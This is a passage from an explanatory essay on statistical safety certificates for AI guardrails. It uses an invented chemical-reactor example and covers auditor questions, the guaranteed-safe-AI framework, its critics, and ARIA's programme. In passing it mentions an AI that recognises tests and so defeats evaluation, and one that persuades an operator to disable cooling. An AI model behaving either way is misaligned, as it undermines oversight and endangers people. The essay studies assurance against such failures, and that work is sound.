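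Suppose measurements of the heat of reaction show that a run with less than 400 kg of feedstock cannot reach 180 °C, even if everything reacts at once with the heaters on full and no cooling. The plant then needs trial evidence only for runs of 400 kg or more. This argument fails if the heat sets off a second reaction that nobody measured.

Including the cooling system saves the most trials. As with the coolant pumps, the engineers multiply two bounds, this time assuming that the cooling system fails independently of the guardrail. They split the 5% between the bounds, so the 3 in the formula becomes 3.7. With their 30,000 guardrail trials and 3,700 clean tests of the cooling system, the bound on the total risk is about 0.0006, which meets the target. But they avoid nearly 15 million trials only by assuming independence. If the runs that the guardrail misses are also the ones that overwhelm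 the cooling system, the engineers have almost no evidence that the risk is this low.

### An auditor's questions

Prediction and assurance are different tasks, as Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out. Operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety limits often remain outside the world model, so the certificate has to list them. An auditor could check them in this order:

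1. What event does the bound cover? Here it is a proposal that the guardrail releases and that overheats the vessel. If the guardrail released only 3,000 of the 30,000 proposals, the bound per released run is 0.001. Over 1,000 released runs the sum is 1, even before any allowance for shift, so a buyer who takes "proposals" to mean "runs" has no guarantee.

2. Over what population? Suppose the trials used 300 drums of feedstock, with 100 trials per drum, and a run is dangerous only if the drum is bad. The plant then has 300 independent cases instead of 30,000, and up to 1% of drums could be bad.

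3. Who labelled harm, and how? If the labelling catches only half of the overheated runs, the bound doubles. If the thermometer failed in 30 runs and the engineers count those as harmful, the bound rises to 0.0014, fourteen times as high. Dropping those runs would be worse, since extreme heat may be what broke the thermometer.

4. When did the engineers fix the policy? They should record the exact versions of the planner and the guardrail before the first trial. A plant that retrains its network every month gets about 300 trials per version, which support a bound of only 1%.

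5. What did they reuse? If a guardrail fails a trial, the engineers may repair it and start again with fresh trials, but repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. They can allot half of δ to the first attempt, a quarter to the second and an eighth to the third. The third attempt then needs about 51,000 clean trials to support 0.0001, so the auditor has to see the failed attempts too.

6. What happens when the guardrail abstains? The bound counts a blocked proposal as harmless, so a guardrail that blocks everything has a perfect record. Suppose it blocks 90% of proposals and the plant runs a fallback setting instead, which overheats once in 10,000 runs. That adds 0.00009 per proposal and nearly doubles the bound.

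The last question matters even more when a system's controller cannot be switched off safely. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in traffic. They recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong and having a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The trials should then cover the backup and the switch to it as well as the main controller.

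### Where a wrapped model falls in the guaranteed safe AI scheme

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if engineers succeeded in building it. The reactor examples are invented:

| Level | World model | For the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | A record of clean trials |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The network that predicts temperatures |
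| 2 | A learned model that generates causal models, which engineers test against specific human-made ones | A network that proposes reaction mechanisms and gives enough weight to those chemists already know |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for heat and flow that chemists have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A simplified heat model whose limits provably contain the true temperature |
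| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule that the controller never requests less than a minimum coolant flow |

A wrapper measures the size of the network's errors but doesn't make its reasoning easier to inspect, so the network stays at Level 1. The certificate from 30,000 clean trials doesn't use the network's predictions, and would be equally valid if the guardrail had released proposals by tossing a coin. That argument therefore belongs at Level 0, even though the guardrail contains a Level 1 model.

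Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. Standardised tests are at Level 2, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at Level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. The reactor's certificate gives a number, as a Level 9 verifier would, but that number comes from tests and is wrong with probability up to δ. One advantage of the certificate is that its trials measure the real reactor. A Level 9 bound applies to the world model, so someone still has to show that the model matches the reactor.

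Researchers are trying to make learned models easier to verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that build a symbolic abstraction alongside their predictive model, so that formal tools can analyse it. It cites work on learning world models with a measurable abstraction error. According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), however, the most rigorous guarantee for a learned world model so far concerns the structure of its internal representation and doesn't limit the error of individual predictions. That guarantee also assumes Gaussian statistics and stationary noise. A wrapper around the model does limit prediction errors, but only on average.

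### How model errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for carrying a proof about the model over to the world. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. Then

P(the policy meets the specification in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

The formal definition lets a world model return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so the reactor's model could treat every temperature in the wrapper's prediction set as possible. The verifier would then have to show that the plan is safe for all of them. The model would be wrong when the true temperature falls outside the set, so ε would be the wrapper's miss rate.

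The formula assumes that ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that all earlier predictions were right. Conformal prediction guarantees only an average miss rate, even for exchangeable cases. If ε bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee drops to 1 − nε. With ε = 0.01% and 1,000 steps, the difference is small (90.0% instead of 90.5%), but with ε = 1% and 100 steps, the guarantee falls from 37% to zero. In either case, the bound must also hold for the actions the policy chooses, including those a planner found by searching for high yields.

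For a total risk of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million. To establish that by counting errors, the engineers need 3 million error-free predictions, or 15 million if the likelihood ratio can reach five. These are the same numbers as before, but the test is harder to pass because a prediction can be wrong even when no harm occurs. A world model therefore reduces the need for data only if evidence other than error counts supports ε, as the heat measurements did for small runs.

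### Do statistical bounds suffice?

Dalrymple and colleagues think empirical testing is not enough, at least when the stakes are high. They argue that every empirical evaluation relies on fairly strong assumptions about how closely tests resemble deployment, and that a system that recognises tests would violate those assumptions. They expect a model-based approach to become necessary once AI systems substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or begin to act autonomously. Until then, they favour a mixture of methods, including tests that need few resources.

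*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) supports part of this view. It matches categories of AI risk with conformal methods that could reduce them. It lists a validity guarantee for poor calibration and conformal testing for poor generalisation, but no method for misaligned objectives or for security and privacy.

Max Tegmark, one of the paper's co-authors, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are. Drug regulators rely mainly on clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring a quantitative bound but not any particular way of obtaining one, including proof.

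Critics doubt that a world model can provide such guarantees. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not the physical world. Engineers formally verified the Perseverance lander's software before it reached Mars in 2021, but the proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software and programming. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden defects or backdoors. The reactor's auditor faces the same problem, and recording the software version solves only part of it.

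Dickson mainly objects that numbers for physical systems are estimates, while advocates promise failure rates of zero. This is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept an upper bound on the probability of harm. According to a reply published with the essay, Dickson also ignores their more modest proposals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list is much easier than predicting what an unknown virus would do to a human body.

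The objection is stronger for harms that require the second kind of prediction. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biological models that some proposals require are far beyond the state of the art. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

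Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers can separate the parts of the world that matter for safety from the rest. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, one commenter argued that a model that can tell safe code from code that exploits an unknown vulnerability would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it checks, and that a model that can't would have to block all code. A defender of the programme replied that the model has to predict only the variables in the specification, just as engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. The commenter answered that those few variables may depend on almost anything.

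Both are right, but about different cases. Chemists can bound the heat released by 400 kg of feedstock separately because it doesn't depend on the AI's intentions, but chemistry alone can't predict whether an operator will obey a persuasive message to disable the cooling.

The defender also conceded that people might not trust a black-box model trained to predict harm directly, unless perhaps it came with a guarantee from learning theory. A wrapper could supply that guarantee, but the auditor would have to check all the assumptions behind it.

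*The Singapore Consensus* describes quantitative bounds like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors as a research goal that is still out of reach for frontier AI systems. It also notes that guarantees can cover individual modules, which would reduce how much people have to control actively. The reactor's certificate could realistically be used this way, since it covers one guardrail and one kind of harm.

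### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting these ideas into practice through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple first directed. The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems, because frontier models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive anyway.

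ARIA then moved its applied work towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. ARIA dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, the category that includes the reactor. Nora Ammann, the current director, says that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

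The programme still aims for quantitative guarantees, but it doesn't rely on calibration data for them. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the updated thesis of May 2026, allows specifications that cap the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The certificates it lists are mathematical objects such as barrier functions, which show that a modelled system starting in a safe state cannot reach an unsafe one. None is a bound calculated from test results. Dalrymple likewise values proofs because they must hold in all cases, not just test cases.

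A run-time monitor later checks whether observations are consistent with the model. Conformal methods could be used for this check, although the thesis doesn't name them. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

The move to software suits this approach because a program is already a formal object. A model of it can be nearly exact, so ε can be very small without millions of trials. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A model of software can still leave something out, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Industrial process control is still on the thesis's list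 of possible applications, but a plant that wanted such a certificate today would first have to show that its model matches the reactor.
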